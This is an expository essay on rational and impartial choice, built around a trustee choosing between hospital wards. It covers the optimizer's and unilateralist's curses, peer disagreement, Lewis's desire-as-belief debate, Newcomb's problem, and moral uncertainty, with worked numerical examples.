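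James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an oil field is likely to win it and pay too much. In the optimizer's curse, a single judge compares many options and picks the one that looks best. That option can look best because it is best or because the judge has overestimated it, and usually both are partly true.

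The projects don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Smith and Winkler's proof is short:

1. Call the project she chooses C and the project that is really best B. They may be the same project.
2. Her estimate of C is at least as high as her estimate of B, or she would not have chosen C.
3. The true value of C is no higher than the true value of B, because B is the best.
4. So if she subtracts the estimate from the true value, the result for C is never greater than the result for B.
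5. For B, this result averages zero, because her estimates are right on average and B was the best project before she estimated anything.
6. So for C it averages zero or less. If there is any chance that her errors will lead her to a worse project, it averages less than zero.

If she is equally unsure about every project and has no other reason to tell them apart, correcting for the curse should lower her high estimates without changing their order, so her choice stays the same. The order can change when some estimates are less certain than others.

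To make the correction, she needs to know what projects of this kind are usually worth before she looks at the evidence for any particular one. Statisticians call this a prior. Suppose such projects average 5 on some scale of value, with a variance of 4. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so most of the projects fall between 1 and 9.) Good A is a promising new therapy. The trustee estimates its value at 12, but from a small pilot study, so her error variance is 12. Good B is a familiar treatment. She estimates its value at 9 from years of records, so her error variance is only 1.

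If values and errors both follow a bell curve, the best corrected estimate lies between the prior average and her original estimate. The fraction of the gap that she should keep is

prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

| | Original estimate | Fraction of the gap to keep | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good A | 12 | 4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 0.25 | 5 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.75 |
| Good B | 9 | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2 |

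Good A looked better by 3 points and now looks worse by almost 1.5. The pilot study was too small to justify believing that A is so much better than a typical project.

All of this depends on a prior that the trustee may have more or less made up, but she can at least find out how wrong it would have to be to change her choice. If she keeps the variance at 4, A ranks above B only if the average project is worth more than about 7.6. If she keeps the average at 5, A ranks above B only if the variance is more than about 13.7, meaning that projects differ from one another nearly twice as much as she assumed. Both changes are large, so she can be fairly comfortable with B. If a small change had reversed the ranking, she would have done better to pay for a larger study of A.

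Past records can also replace some of the guesswork. If her estimates of earlier projects had a variance of 16 and their errors had a variance of 12, then the true values must have had a variance of about 4, since the variances of independent quantities add. With only a few past projects, this figure would be rough, and she could spread her credence over several priors.

She can't avoid the problem by refusing to have a prior. If she takes the original estimates at face value, she is acting as if she had a very strange prior, in which a project worth 5,000 seemed just as likely as a project worth 5 before she saw any evidence.

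A prior can, however, make the trustee too sceptical of high estimates. On a bell curve with an average of 5 and a variance of 4, only about one project in 4,300 is worth 12 or more. If a few treatments are enormously better than the rest, as some people who study charities believe, a trustee who uses this curve will dismiss the projects she most wants to find. A prior can also hide favouritism. A trustee who feels sure that local projects tend to be better could use this to favour the nearby ward whatever the evidence. She should write her prior down before she sees the estimates, and use the same one for both wards unless she has a reason for the difference that would persuade someone with no relatives in either.

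### When any one person can act

A similar selection can happen among people, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and one player decides it would be more fun to tell the coach in advance. The others disagree, but any one player can reveal the plan without their agreement.

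Suppose five medical charities each have an early report on a new painkiller, and any of them could publish it. Publishing would do more harm than good, because patients would give up treatments that work better, so let the true value of publishing be -1. Each charity estimates this value independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Each has about a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. The report stays private only if all five decide correctly, which has a probability of 0.84^5, or about 42%. The chance that at least one charity publishes is therefore about 58%. With ten charities, it would be about 82%.

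Each charity may be careful, well-meaning and as good a judge as the others. But the decision falls to whichever has the highest estimate, and that estimate is likely to be too high. If every charity had to agree before any could publish, they would instead err toward publishing too little. A report whose publication was worth +1 would then have a 58% chance of being vetoed by at least one of them.

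If the charities can talk to each other, the best remedy is to share their estimates. When their errors are independent, the average of five estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.45 and about a 1% chance of being above zero. A majority vote would be wrong about 3% of the time.

If the charities can't talk to each other, each can require a larger margin before it acts. Suppose each publishes only if its estimate is above 0.83. The chance that at least one of them publishes the harmful report then falls back to 16%, the same as for a single charity acting on its own estimate. If publishing were actually worth +1, the chance that at least one of the five went ahead would still be about 98%. The right margin depends on how many others could act and how large everyone's errors are, and a charity may have to guess at both.

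Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity for such situations. Roughly, people should be reluctant enough to act alone that the expected results are as good as if the whole group had decided. They can follow this principle without changing their minds. A charity that still thinks the report should come out can say so, lose the vote and not publish it.

The argument for the principle applies to people who want the same thing and disagree only because each of them sometimes makes honest mistakes. The principle therefore doesn't require an employee to keep quiet about a dangerous drug just because four managers would rather not mention it. Managers with bonuses at stake are not independent judges of whether the public should know, so their silence is poor evidence that publishing would do harm.

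The charities also have to make their own estimates before they compare them. If four of them copied the one with the best reputation, the average of the five estimates would be no more accurate than that charity's estimate alone.

### Is it partial to trust oneself over an equal?

A charity that publishes its own estimate when four equally good judges disagree with it gives that estimate all the weight. In the simpler case of two judges, Elga's equal weight view implies that the trustee should not favour her own patient count over that of a colleague with an equally good record.

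One argument for this view rests on accuracy rather than fairness. Suppose the two judges' errors are independent and each has a variance of 1. The trustee's error variance is then 1 if she relies only on her own report, 0.68 if she gives it four times the weight of her colleague's, and 0.5, the minimum, if she weights them equally. Giving her own report extra weight therefore makes her less accurate on average. If both judges relied on the same faulty records, averaging would help less, but she would still have no reason to prefer her own figure.

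Equal weight doesn't oblige anyone to take every opinion seriously. On Elga's view, you should weigh each person's opinion by how likely you would have thought them to be right before you worked through the question yourself, given the circumstances of the disagreement. In a variation on the restaurant example, your friend announces that each person's share is $450, which is more than the entire bill. You needn't split the difference, because you would have said beforehand that anyone who came up with such a figure had probably made a mistake. A stranger at the next table would have said the same. The trustee can apply the test she used for her reasons about the wards. If she leaves out which counter she was, the fact that one of the counters had been awake all night still supports her figure, but the fact that the count is hers no longer does.

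Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person has reasoned. Suppose the trustee read the records correctly and her colleague skipped a page. The records support her figure, so it seems odd that she should move halfway towards his mistake just because he is usually reliable. Kelly is surely right about what the records support. But her colleague also thinks he read them correctly, so if they are advised to stand firm when they have reasoned well, both will think they should. They would do better to read the records again together, and to use the average if they must decide before they can do that.

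Enoch gives a subtler defence of trusting yourself. Suppose a woman believes that the ward has 50 patients and her colleague says 40. From her point of view he has made an error, which is a reason to think a little less of his reliability. Her reason for marking him down is that the ward has 50 patients, not that she believes it has, so she isn't treating her opinion as special because it is hers. She can therefore side with herself without being partial in the crudest way. But her colleague can mark her down in the same way, and an observer would have no reason to follow either of them. Where they can check past counts against hospital records, the records should settle how much each of them deserves to be trusted. Any weight she gives herself beyond that looks like partiality to herself as a judge in place of partiality to herself as a daughter.

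We rarely have such records for questions of value. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about many related questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of the related questions, so neither considers the other an equally good judge of abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require them to give each other's opinions equal weight. The trustee may be in the same position with a colleague who thinks that longer lives matter more than relief from pain, if they have also disagreed for years about sedation and when to stop treatment.

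This makes the equal weight view easier to accept, since it no longer requires people to give up every controversial opinion, but also easier to evade. A trustee who counts each old disagreement as her colleague's mistake will always conclude that he is not quite her equal, and he will conclude the same about her if he counts the same way. She can't prove that she is being fair to him, but she can try to remember what she thought of his judgement before she knew his answer. If she would have been glad to let him decide the question last week, his answer is a poor reason to stop trusting him now.

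## Turning an estimate of value into a strength of desire

Even after the trustee has corrected her figures as well as she can, her wants may not match them. She might believe the distant project is better and still want the nearby one more. How strongly should a rational person want something, given how valuable she believes it is?

The American philosopher David Lewis came to this question through a dispute about motivation. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) imagines a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, and is sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered.

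Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume hold that only desire moves people to act. An anti-Humean could object that you voted against everything you desired, and that your belief about what was good moved you. Lewis, who sided with Hume, replied that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward with pleasure to having Neiss as a colleague, so that desire is warm. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but it can still decide your vote. Likewise, the trustee can want relief for 60 strangers more than relief for her mother's ward without feeling more strongly about it. Decision theorists judge the strength of a desire by what a person would choose.

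### Desire-as-belief

Lewis gave his opponents a precise thesis to defend, desire-as-belief. It holds that a rational agent desires a thing to the degree that she believes it good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here A is any proposition, such as "the distant ward opens". V(A) is how strongly she desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her credence. If she is 80% sure that it would be good for the ward to open, her desire for it to open should have a strength of 0.8.

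Williams (2010) explains in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that Graham Oddie thinks a well-functioning person's motives would be in harmony with their judgements of value. Desire-as-belief is appealing partly because it is the most obvious way to make that idea exact. It would also give the trustee a simple rule: once she had formed her beliefs about what was good, her ties to the nearby ward could make no further difference to what she wanted.

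The thesis is about rational people, since everyone sometimes wants things they don't believe to be good. Lewis thought of it as a thesis for objectivists about value, but *Desire, expectation, and invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) points out that subjectivists could accept it too, by taking "A is good" to mean "A will satisfy my considered desires". A refutation would therefore be awkward for both objectivists and subjectivists.

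### Lewis's refutation

Lewis published a simpler version of his proof in 1996. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent's desires match her credences about what is good, so V(A) = P(A is good).
2. They must still match after she learns something. So once she learns A, her desire for A equals P(A is good, given A).
3. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance.
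4. So P(A is good, given A) = P(A is good), whatever else she has learned.
5. But some of the things she could learn would make these two credences differ.
6. So desire-as-belief and Invariance can't both be true of a rational agent.

The proof assumes that a rational agent learns by conditionalising, which means she rules out whatever her evidence excludes and scales up her remaining credences by the same factor.

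Suppose the trustee doesn't know whether the distant ward will open, or whether it would be good if it did, since it might take nurses away from other hospitals. She gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. She then hears that only a rival hospital could stop the ward from opening, and that the rival would do so only if the ward was going to be good. This rules out the possibility that the ward stays closed and would have done no good.

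| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| The ward opens, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ward opens, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ward stays closed, but opening it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The ward stays closed, and opening it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **P(opening is good)** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **P(opening is good, given that the ward opens)** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

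After the news, desire-as-belief implies that the trustee's desire for the ward to open should have strength 2/3. Suppose she then learns that it has opened. Her credence that this is good should drop to 1/2, because a ward that the rival left alone is less likely to be good. Desire-as-belief implies that her desire should also drop to 1/2, but Invariance implies that it should stay at 2/3.

Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap between desires and credences can be very large, so it doesn't help to say that they only roughly match. If the trustee had started out only 1% confident that the ward would open, the same news would have raised her credence that opening it was good from 50% to about 99%, but her credence that it was good *given* that it opened would have stayed at 50%.

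Williams doubts that every change of credence of this kind is a coherent way of learning something. That may be right in general, but the news about the rival hospital seems an ordinary thing to learn. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), by Horacio Arló Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi, gives another argument against the thesis, though Bradley and Stefánsson say it also relies on Invariance.

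### Does a thing become less desirable once you know you have it?

In Lewis's argument for Invariance, the agent's desire for A is the average value of the different ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Learning A doesn't change these weights, because they are already conditional on A. Her desire could therefore change only if she changed her mind about the value of one of those ways. Lewis thought she couldn't do this if each way was described completely, including what is good in it. His example was a possibility in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever. He said he had to value this highly, although he gave it almost no credence, because the description specifies what is good.

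Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a complete description of this kind would have to include a claim about its own goodness, such as "and it would be good if all of this were true". People can believe that some things are good without believing that any such descriptions exist.

They also argue that Invariance is false. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a thing's desirability is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, you won't be very excited to hear that you will, but you would be devastated to hear that you won't.

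For example, suppose opening the distant ward is worth 60, one for each patient, and leaving it closed is worth 0. If the trustee's credence that it will open is 0.6, she expects a value of 36. The news that it will open is then worth 60 − 36 = 24 to her, and the news that it won't is worth −36. If her credence rises to 0.9, she expects 54, and the two pieces of news are worth 6 and −54. Once she is certain that the ward will open, the news that it will is worth nothing to her. Similarly, Socrates says in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have.

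Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, had already argued that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, even though Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. This seems right if we measure a desire by the value of news. But the trustee might say she wants to know how much good the ward would do, which is 60 however confident she is that it will open. If she measures her desires from a fixed zero instead of from what she already expects, Invariance looks plausible again, and Lewis's proof still works.

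Bradley and List (2009) show in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that desire-as-belief and Invariance can both hold in some cases. They treat each possibility as a complete description of the facts paired with a complete account of what is good. Suppose the agent's credence in each pair is her credence in the facts multiplied by her credence in the account of the good. The trustee's original credences fit this pattern, since each is 1/2 × 1/2. If she then learns only that the ward has opened, her credence that this is good stays at 1/2, and so does her desire.

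The news about the rival hospital causes trouble because it connects the facts with what is good. Bradley and List think it unsurprising that, given such a connection, learning that a thing is true changes how desirable it seems. In their decathlon example, someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump will prefer athletic ability to depend mostly on jumping. If they learned that they would do well in the 100 metres, they might prefer it to depend mostly on running.

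An agent can therefore safely follow desire-as-belief as long as she learns only facts that have no bearing on what is good. This condition might hold for the trustee's most basic values, such as how much relief from pain matters compared with a longer life. It is less likely to hold for her beliefs about particular projects, since most of what she learns about a ward bears on whether funding it would be good.

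### Being sure that something is good

Desire-as-belief has a simpler problem, which would remain even if Lewis's proof failed. The trustee is certain that relief for 40 patients would be good, and just as certain about relief for 60. On this thesis, she should want both to degree 1 and so have no preference between them.

Bradley and Stefánsson make the same point with a sailing accident. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and are in equal danger. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save Ann alone, meaning that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a 50% chance of saving both. If the strength of your desire for something had to equal your credence that it is good, you would have to be almost 200% sure that saving both was good, which is impossible.

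One defence of the thesis is that you should be less confident that it is good to save Ann. But your credence would then have to be no more than 1/2, or 1/6 if six friends had fallen in. It would be absurd to be no more confident that saving a drowning friend is good than that a die will land on six. Another defence is that saving both friends is only slightly more desirable than saving one. If you were 90% sure that saving Ann was good and 95% sure that saving both was, you would want to save both only about 5% more than to save Ann alone. Yet most people who had pulled Ann out of the water would make a great effort to save Bob too.

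The mistake is to treat confidence that a thing is good as a measure of *how* good it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offered a replacement, desire-as-expectation, on which a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness. In symbols,

V(A) = Σ *i* × P(the world is good to degree *i*, given A),

where Σ means that one adds up the results for every degree of goodness, *i*.

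Suppose the trustee has credence 0.3 that a new painkiller is worth 10 and credence 0.7 that it is worth 2. She should desire it to degree 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Suppose she also has credence 0.6 that a new kind of surgery is worth 10 and credence 0.4 that it is worth nothing, so its expected goodness is 6. She should want the surgery more, even though she is certain that the painkiller is good and only 60% sure that the surgery is.

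She knows that the painkiller is worth either 10 or 2, not 4.4. But if she is going to find out which, 4.4 is how strongly she expects, on average, to want it afterwards. If she wanted it more than that now, she could predict that the evidence would, on average, make her want it less, so she should correct her desire now instead of waiting.

After the news about the rival hospital, the trustee was 2/3 confident that opening the ward would be good, but only 1/2 confident that it would be good if it opened. Broome's formula uses the second figure because it includes the words "given A". If we simplify by counting a good result as 1 and any other as 0, his thesis implies that her desire for the ward to open should have a strength of 1/2. That strength doesn't change when she hears about the rival or learns that the ward has opened, so this version avoids the clash that Lewis found. It also seems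 sensible, because she gets the ward's benefits only if it opens.

Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept desire-as-expectation. They can still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine what is good. Bradley and Stefánsson show that desire-as-expectation follows from Jeffrey's formula once we sort possible worlds by how good they are.

This makes the thesis hard to reject, but it limits what the thesis can do for the trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that "value" in decision theory means value according to the agent in question. If a trustee still counts her mother as 22 patients, and so wants to fund the nearby ward slightly more, her desires fit her figures perfectly. Broome's rule adds no partiality, but it can't remove any already in the figures. To follow objective value, she has to apply the rule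 to impartial figures.

### Letting "good" change its reference

Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whoever is thinking about it and whatever they have learned. Hájek and Pettit suggest instead that the sentence could be indexical, like "I am hungry", so that the proposition it expresses depends on the agent's state of mind. Before the news about the rival hospital, "opening the ward is good" expressed one proposition, and after the news the trustee's credence in that proposition is 2/3. But the sentence might now express a different proposition, in which her credence equals the strength of her desire.

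Lewis had anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". For almost any desire, one can find some proposition that the agent believes to the same degree, but that doesn't make it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics give "A is good" this sort of variable meaning for independent reasons. On the theory Moore called subjectivism, for example, the sentence means that the speaker approves of A. Subjectivism has the same problem as Sen's relative value, because people who seem to disagree about what is good would only be reporting their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit reply that if our minds work alike, a difference in attitudes suggests that one of us has gone wrong, so we still have something to discuss.

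This is a poor solution for an agent who is meant to follow objective value. If the trustee's approval determined what "good" referred to, her desires could match her beliefs about the good no matter how partial she became. Hájek and Pettit's discussion of the word "right" is more useful to her. They describe a view on which goodness is the same for everyone, but the right option for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness according to that person's own credences. When the trustee becomes more confident that the distant ward will open, funding it may become right for her, even though relief is worth no more than before.

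Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts Invariance but argues that Lewis's proof fails for another reason. Let H be the claim that a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell takes it to be trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that its negation would be. On desire-as-belief, H therefore has a desirability of 1 and its negation 0. With the usual averaging rule, this gives V(A) = P(H, given A). Since V(A) is also P(A is good), the credence that A is good must really be a conditional credence. The trustee's table treated "the ward opens" and "opening it is good" as independent claims, so if Campbell is right, it begged the question against desire-as-belief.

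Lewis could reply with a proof from his earlier work on conditionals. Suppose that a proposition C always had the same probability as H given A, whatever the agent learned. If she learned that H was true, the probability of H given A would become 1, and so would the probability of C. If she learned that H was false, both would become 0. So C must have had the same probability as H all along. But by assumption C also had the same probability as H given A, so A could have had no bearing on the probability of H. The trustee could then learn nothing about whether a good state of affairs obtained by learning whether the ward opened.

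Campbell notes that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis used against desire-as-belief, and that philosophers dispute Lewis's results about conditionals. Both points are fair. But Campbell, like Lewis, sets degrees of goodness aside, so this defence doesn't explain why anyone should prefer saving both Ann and Bob to saving Ann alone. It also allows H to differ between people, whereas an agent meant to follow objective value would need a single H for everyone. Lewis described a thesis of that kind, called desire by necessity, and didn't try to refute it. He considered it a form of anti-Humeanism, but not the one he was arguing against.

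### The price of consistency

Broome's thesis has its own difficulty with learning if desires measure the value of news. The credences in his formula are already conditional on A, so they don't change when the agent learns A. But on Jeffrey's theory, her desire for A falls to zero once she is certain of it, so the two sides of the formula would no longer be equal.

Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by letting the degrees of goodness change too. When the trustee's credence that the ward will open is 0.6, the possibilities in which it opens are good to degree 24. When her credence is 0.9, the same possibilities are good to degree 6, and when she is certain, they are good to degree 0. Broome's formula then holds at every stage and is consistent with decision theory. The drawback is that "good to degree 24" no longer refers to a fixed set of possibilities. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this,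 and use the same idea to defend a version of desire-as-belief with many degrees of goodness.

The trustee can still follow an objective ranking of the possibilities, even though the figures change with her expectations. As she becomes more confident that the ward will open, the figures for opening it and leaving it closed both fall, but opening it is always 60 better. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that the numbers themselves are objective. Bradley and Stefánsson find that view implausible, because they think numbers merely represent comparisons, as degrees of temperature represent which things are warmer than others.

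A result published a year earlier is more worrying for Broome. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that desire-as-expectation and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. This doesn't prove the thesis false, since one of the other conditions might be at fault, just as Invariance may be at fault in Lewis's proof. But anyone who recommends Broome's rule that desires should follow expected objective value has to say which of the other conditions they would give up.

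### Good news and good results

Decision theorists all agree that desirability is a kind of expected value, according to *Supposition and Choice*. But they disagree about how to weight an act's outcomes. Evidential decision theory, which includes Jeffrey's, uses the probability of each outcome *given* that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the outcome *would* come about if she performed it.

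To see the difference, suppose a donor who predicts people's choices with 90% accuracy offers the trustee two envelopes. The open one contains enough money to relieve one patient. The sealed one contains enough to relieve 60 if the donor predicted that she would take only that envelope, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. If she takes only the sealed envelope, she can expect to relieve 0.9 × 60 = 54 patients. If she takes both, she can expect to relieve 0.1 × 60 + 1 = 7. Evidential decision theory therefore favours taking only the sealed envelope. But the donor has already sealed it, so whatever it contains, she would relieve one more patient by taking both than by taking it alone.

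This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. If the trustee's desires follow the value of news, she will want to take only the sealed envelope, even though she knows that taking both would do more good. *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* argues that evidential decision theory is incompatible with options having objective values. The paper holds that the argument from Newcomb's problem fails, and relies instead on the more general claim in its title. Its authors disagree about what to conclude, and one of them is inclined to give up the idea that options have objective values.

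The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues on his blog that decision theories that recommend taking only the sealed envelope are at fault. He thinks a theory of rational choice should never imply that a morally perfect agent is irrational for doing what she knows she morally ought to do. This seems the better response for someone trying to follow objective value. Lewis offered a way to reduce the conflict by using causal decision theory for choices and evidential decision theory for desires. The trustee could then hope to learn that she had taken only the sealed envelope and still be right to take both.

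Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggested using causal decision theory for desires too, which would block Lewis's original proof against desire-as-belief. Williams shows that, with some further assumptions, one can rebuild the proof in several formulations of causal decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the change would not help with Ann and Bob, since a causal decision theorist would also be almost certain that saving Ann was good and think saving both about twice as valuable. A causal version of desire-as-expectation avoids this problem because it allows for degrees of goodness. For the trustee's two wards, it gives the same answer as Broome's version, since nobody has predicted which ward she will choose and used that prediction to decide how many patients the ward can help.

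## Acting for the good when unsure what is good

On Broome's rule, the trustee should want each project to the degree of its expected goodness, so her credences matter as much as her figures. She may doubt the facts, such as whether the distant ward will ever open. Or she may know what each project would achieve but be unsure how to value it, for example how relief from pain compares with a longer life.

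### The drug the doctor should give

Philosophers often discuss doubt about facts using an example Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through the case with numbers. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief is worth 90 and John's death is worth −100. If we treat drug A as certain to bring relief, and B and C as equally likely to be the cure, the expected values are:

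- Drug A: 90
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Drug C: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0

Jill should give drug A, although she knows it isn't the best drug. If she looked for the drug most likely to be the best, she would reject A, because its chance is zero. On these figures, she should switch to B only if better evidence makes her more than 95% sure that it is the cure. If John's death counted as −10,000, which seems more realistic for someone with a rash, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

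This raises a difficulty for a trustee who wills only that the money go to whichever project is in fact best. A doctor who resolved to give "whichever drug is in fact best" would rule out the one drug she should give. Someone who acts for the sake of the good has to care about how good or bad each result might be, not only about choosing the best option.

### Does "ought" follow the facts or the evidence?

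Suppose Jill gives John drug A, and drug B was the cure. Did she do what she ought to have done? G. E. Moore thought that the right action is the one with the best actual results, and that praise and blame are separate. On his view, Jill did the wrong thing but doesn't deserve blame. Peter Graham has more recently defended the idea that obligation depends on the facts. Jackson and Michael Zimmerman think it depends on the value of each option given the evidence, so on their view Jill did what she ought to have done.

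Jackson and Zimmerman can point out that we would blame Jill for giving John drug B even if it happened to cure him, and that "Give him whichever drug will cure him" is useless advice to someone who doesn't know which drug that is. But Moore's view fits the way people ask for advice. If a colleague who had read the test results told Jill that she ought to give John drug B, she would take this as the answer to her question rather than reply that, on her evidence, the colleague was mistaken.

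Zimmerman also argues from the principle that conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe to be wrong. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug A, so she can't believe that giving it is wrong, even though she is certain that another drug would have better results. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reject this principle in favour of a weaker one, that conscientious people don't do what they believe to be wrong *instead of something they believe to be right*. Jill doesn't believe that giving B is right, or that giving C is. A follower of Moore can therefore say that she is conscientious when she knowingly does a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one.

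Some philosophers think that "ought" has more than one legitimate sense, and this seems the most sensible conclusion. Everyone in the dispute can agree that Jill should choose drug A. The trustee can likewise say that the facts determine which project is better and that her evidence determines which one she should fund.

Her belief can also differ from what her evidence supports. Suppose she is 90% sure that the distant ward will open, but an unread builder's report in her bag would justify only 30%. The distant ward's expected value is 0.9 × 60 = 54 if she uses her own estimate, which is more than the certain 40 from the nearby ward, but only 0.3 × 60 = 18 if she uses the report's. The evidence is the better standard for someone who wants to be impartial, since otherwise she could justify a favourite project by leaving unwelcome reports unread.

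### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

In 1971, R. Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of right, which specifies what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. A theory can succeed as one and fail as the other. "Fund the project that will do the most good" may be the correct criterion, but a trustee who doesn't know which project will do the most good needs another way to choose. She could accept Moore's standard and still use expected value to decide.

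Fred Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impossible to use shouldn't turn to expected utility for help, because he doubts that it is much more practical. Jill's case makes the calculation look easy because it comes with three drugs and a figure for each result. A real doctor would have to list every treatment and everything it might lead to, then find a probability and a value for each result, which nobody does in a ten-minute appointment.

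Expected value may therefore be another standard that people can usually only approximate. A doctor might follow the rule "never risk a patient's life to treat a rash", which would give the right answer in Jill's case without arithmetic. The trustee has only two wards and plenty of time, so she can calculate the expected value of each option.

### When the doubt is about value

MacAskill and colleagues adapt Jackson's example to cover uncertainty about value. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. She knows how much welfare each patient would have under each option. But she thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or the same value as human welfare.

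| | If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | If it counts as much as Anne's | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 49 + 49 = 98 | 73.5 |
| Give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is only slightly worse than the best option on either view. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be morally reckless for Susan to do anything else.

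They call the general rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. It works like expected value, with moral theories in place of outcomes:

EC(A) = Σ P(T) × CW(A on T),

where P(T) is a person's credence in the moral theory T, and CW(A on T) is how choiceworthy option A is on that theory.

Some people think this treatment doesn't suit morality, because basic moral truths don't vary by chance. If a chimpanzee's welfare matters, there was never a 50% chance that it wouldn't. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a bet on the thousandth digit of pi. That digit couldn't have been different, but if you haven't worked it out and someone offers you a dollar if it is a 7, you should pay up to ten cents for the bet. They also imagine a woman who is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether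 chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

Suppose the trustee is comparing good A, a year's relief from pain for ten patients, with good B, an extra year of life for ten others. She values a year's relief for one patient at 1. Her credence is 0.7 that an extra year of life is worth 0.9 and 0.3 that it is worth 1.5. A is worth 10 on either view, while B is worth 9 on the more likely view and 15 on the other.

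- There is a 0.7 chance that A is better by 1, which counts 0.7 in favour of A.
- There is a 0.3 chance that B is better by 5, which counts 1.5 in favour of B.

B comes out ahead by 0.8, although she thinks A is probably better. She should choose A only if her credence in the more likely view is above 5/6, or about 83%.

A trustee who followed the likelier view would choose A. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a policy like this, called My Favourite Theory. It ignores how much is at stake, and its answer can depend on how a person divides up the theories. Suppose the trustee notices that her likelier view comes in three versions, which differ only over patients she will never meet, and she gives them credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. The theory she finds most likely is now the one that favours B, at 0.3, so she would have to switch to B without learning anything against A. Gustafsson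 later gave up the policy because it can lead to a series of choices that is worse, on every theory the person takes seriously, than another series she could have chosen.

Expected choiceworthiness has the opposite weakness, because it can let an unlikely theory decide the choice. If the trustee had only 1% credence in a view on which B was better by 500, that view would count 5 in favour of B, while everything else she believed would count less than 1 in favour of A. She could ignore very small credences, but any cut-off seems arbitrary, and small risks add up. She could cap the total value that any number of patients can contribute, but relief for one patient doesn't seem to matter less because others have already had it. She should at least distrust the figure of 500, because the optimizer's curse applies to it just as it did to a high estimate from a small study.

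### Comparing units across theories

The sum for goods A and B assumed that a unit of value is the same size on both views. The trustee made this true by counting a year's relief as 1 whichever view was correct. She could just as well have counted an extra year of life as 1. Relief would then be worth 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 on the likelier view and 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 on the other. A would be better by 1.11 on the likelier view, and B by 3.33 on the other. B would still win, but by only 0.22.

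With slightly different credences, the choice of unit would determine which option scored higher, even though nothing about the patients had changed. If she gave the likelier view a credence of 0.8, B would score higher by 1.0 to 0.8 with relief as the unit, and A would score higher by 0.89 to 0.67 with life as the unit. Each view specifies how relief compares with life, but neither specifies how a unit on one view compares with a unit on the other.

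She can make progress by identifying what she is unsure about. If she is confident about how bad pain is and unsure only how much value a longer life adds, she should hold the value of relief constant. Christian Tarsney's dissertation *Rationality and Moral Risk* develops the related idea that the content of moral theories, including the claims that underlie their value judgements, should guide how people compare them. But it is harder to find common ground between utilitarianism and a theory that forbids killing an innocent person to save five, because it is unclear what would make breaking that prohibition worse, or less bad, than letting four more people die.

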